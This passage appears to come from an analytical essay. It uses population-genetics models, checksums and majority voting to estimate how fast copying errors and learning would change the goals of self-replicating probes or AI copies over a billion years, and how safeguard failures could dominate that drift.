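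Copying depth has the next widest range and is easy to confuse with the number of copies. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, estimates that self-replicating probes would need about 100 billion replications to reach every star in the galaxy. A human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, often without developing cancer, so Wiley thinks the risk of a runaway mutant probe is small. The total number of replications is the right number for that risk, because one runaway could be enough to cause a disaster.

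For neutral details, the number of steps behind each copy matters more. If probes hop between stars five light years apart, a lineage could cross the galaxy in about 20,000 steps. At an error rate of 10^−15, the 100 billion replications would flip about 100 bits in total, but a probe at the end of a 20,000-step chain would have a one-in-50,000 chance of carrying a changed bit.

To work out how fast errors accumulate from an error rate per step, we also need to know the number of steps per year. Wiley points out that a computer has to recharge every bit in its main memory thousands of times a second because the charge leaks away. If each recharge had a 10^−15 chance of permanently flipping a bit, the average bit would flip once in about 32,000 years, even at a thousand recharges a second.

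A check on the whole file protects every bit, so it reduces u rather than f0. Wiley mentions Frank Tipler's idea of building restrictions into probes so that mutated ones never start working, and suggests that a checksum might be enough. A 64-bit checksum would miss about one random error in 18 billion billion, reducing an error rate of 10^−9 to about 5 × 10^−29.

Inherited changes from learning add to u, however accurate the copying is. If each lineage reinterprets one randomly chosen detail every million years, it accumulates about 1,000 changes in a billion years, the same as with an error rate of 10^−12. An error rate of 10^−30 is therefore realistic only if inherited changes from learning are just as rare.

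### Together or apart

Ne determines whether the copies change together. The table compares two populations after a billion years of yearly copying at an error rate of 10^−9. Each population starts with identical copies and stays constant in size.

| | Ne of 100 | Ne of a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a successful neutral variant to reach every copy | 200 years | 2 trillion years |
| Changed bits in the average copy | 432,000 | 432,000 |
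| Bits on which two copies differ | About 0.2 | About 491,000 |
| Original bits that a majority vote would recover | 568,000 | Practically all |

Two trillion years is about 145 times the universe's present age, which is 13.8 billion years according to observations described in the Simons Foundation's *New View of Nature's Oldest Light Adds Fresh Twist to Debate* (2020). *A DESI universe with time-dependent dark energy is 119 Myr younger* (2025) finds that dark energy that varies over time would lower this age by less than 200 million years, which would barely change the comparison. A typical takeover would fit into a billion years of yearly copying only if Ne were below about 500 million.

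If the trillion copies replicated every hour, a takeover would need only about 230 million years.

In the population of a trillion, the average bit still has its original value in about 57 per cent of copies. This share varies by less than one percentage point from bit to bit, so taking the majority value of each bit across the copies would recover the original goal.

A vote is less reliable if the population grows slowly from a single copy, because a large share of the descendants inherit early errors. In *Majority rule has transition ratio 4 on Yule trees*, Mossel and Steel (2014) proved that when lineages split at random and never die out, a majority vote stays informative indefinitely if lineages split more than four times as often as a bit flips. If they split less often, every method eventually does no better than guessing, even with a complete family tree.

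At an error rate of 10^−9, each lineage would have to split more than once every 250 million years. If the population grew steadily from one copy to a trillion over the billion years, lineages would split about once every 36 million years. The theorem then implies that a vote would recover at least about 93 per cent of the bits.

### If every change does slight harm

Now suppose each changed bit reduces replication by one part in a million, so s is −10^−6. The table uses an error rate of 10^−15 and the fixation formula from Kimura (1962).

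| Ne | Takeover rate relative to neutral | Expected takeovers in a billion years | Harmful changes in the average copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.98% or more | 1 | 1 |
| 1 million | 31% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1 billion | About 10^−865 | Practically none | 0.001 |

When the effective population size (Ne) is 100, selection makes no noticeable difference. When Ne is a billion, even a neutral variant would need about two billion years to spread to every copy, so few could do so within a billion years. When selection removes harmful changes as fast as new errors add them, only about one copy in a thousand carries any harmful change.

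Such small disadvantages can add up. With an Ne of 100 and an error rate of 10^−9, about 432,000 harmful changes would accumulate in a billion years. If their effects multiply, the copies would replicate about 35 per cent more slowly than the original, although selection would have had almost no effect on any single change.

At that error rate, Muller's ratchet would make a large population less safe than the fixation formula suggests. Each copying would introduce 0.001 harmful errors on average, so without reverse errors, only a fraction e^(−1000) of a very large population would be undamaged. Even a population of a billion copies would therefore lose its least damaged members and accumulate harmful errors.

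### What the calculation leaves out

A changed bit doesn't always change a goal. If the goal includes the diameter of a sphere written in binary, flipping the last digit might alter it by less than an atom's width, while flipping the first could halve it. A single flip might also turn "sphere" into "cube". If one flip in a hundred affected what a copy would build, an error rate of 10^−15 would give each lineage about a 1 per cent chance of a meaningful change in a billion years. At 10^−9, about 4,300 of the changed bits would matter, which is probably enough to change almost any goal.

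Changes may also have different effects in combination. *Mating system and speciation I* models pairs of genetic changes that spread separately but are incompatible together. Among 1,000 changed bits there are about 500,000 pairs, so if one pair in 100,000 altered the goal in a way that neither change did alone, there would be about five such alterations. Because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of changes, a goal could remain nearly intact for a long time and then change quickly. A harmful combination would no longer be neutral, so selection or auditors could start to act on it.

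The most serious omission may be that an early change can alter the error rate itself. Six of the 12 populations in Lenski's long-running experiment with *E. coli* evolved much higher mutation rates, according to *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment* (Maddamsetti and Grant, 2020). Mutation rates later fell in three of those six, in one case almost to the original level.

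Such faults can appear quickly and have large effects. *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* reports four likely examples within 100 generations. In *Polygenic Adaptation and Clonal Interference Enable Sustained Diversity in Experimental Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a single change to a DNA-repair gene made mutations 116 times as common.

If a fault made errors 116 times as common after the first million years, a lineage that started with an error rate of 10^−15 would end the billion years with about 116 changed bits instead of one. A fault that disabled voting could raise the rate to 10^−6, as in the earlier example of unprotected storage. The goal would then be nearly saturated after another million years. Repairing the fault later would lower the error rate again but would not recover the lost details.

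Even a very unlikely fault can account for most of the expected change. At an error rate of 10^−30, the expected number of changed bits is 10^−15. But suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the safeguards fail near the start and leave an error rate of 10^−9. That possibility adds about 0.0004 to the expected number, over 400 billion times the original figure. A prediction of how well such a goal would last therefore depends more on how the safeguards might fail than on the error rate when they work.

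The error rate could also fall over time. Forethought's report on lock-in notes that an institution doesn't have to be perfectly stable from the beginning, because it can invest in more stability later. If an AI started with an error rate of 10^−9 and made errors ten times rarer every thousand years, only about one of its million bits would change over a billion years, most likely in the first thousand.
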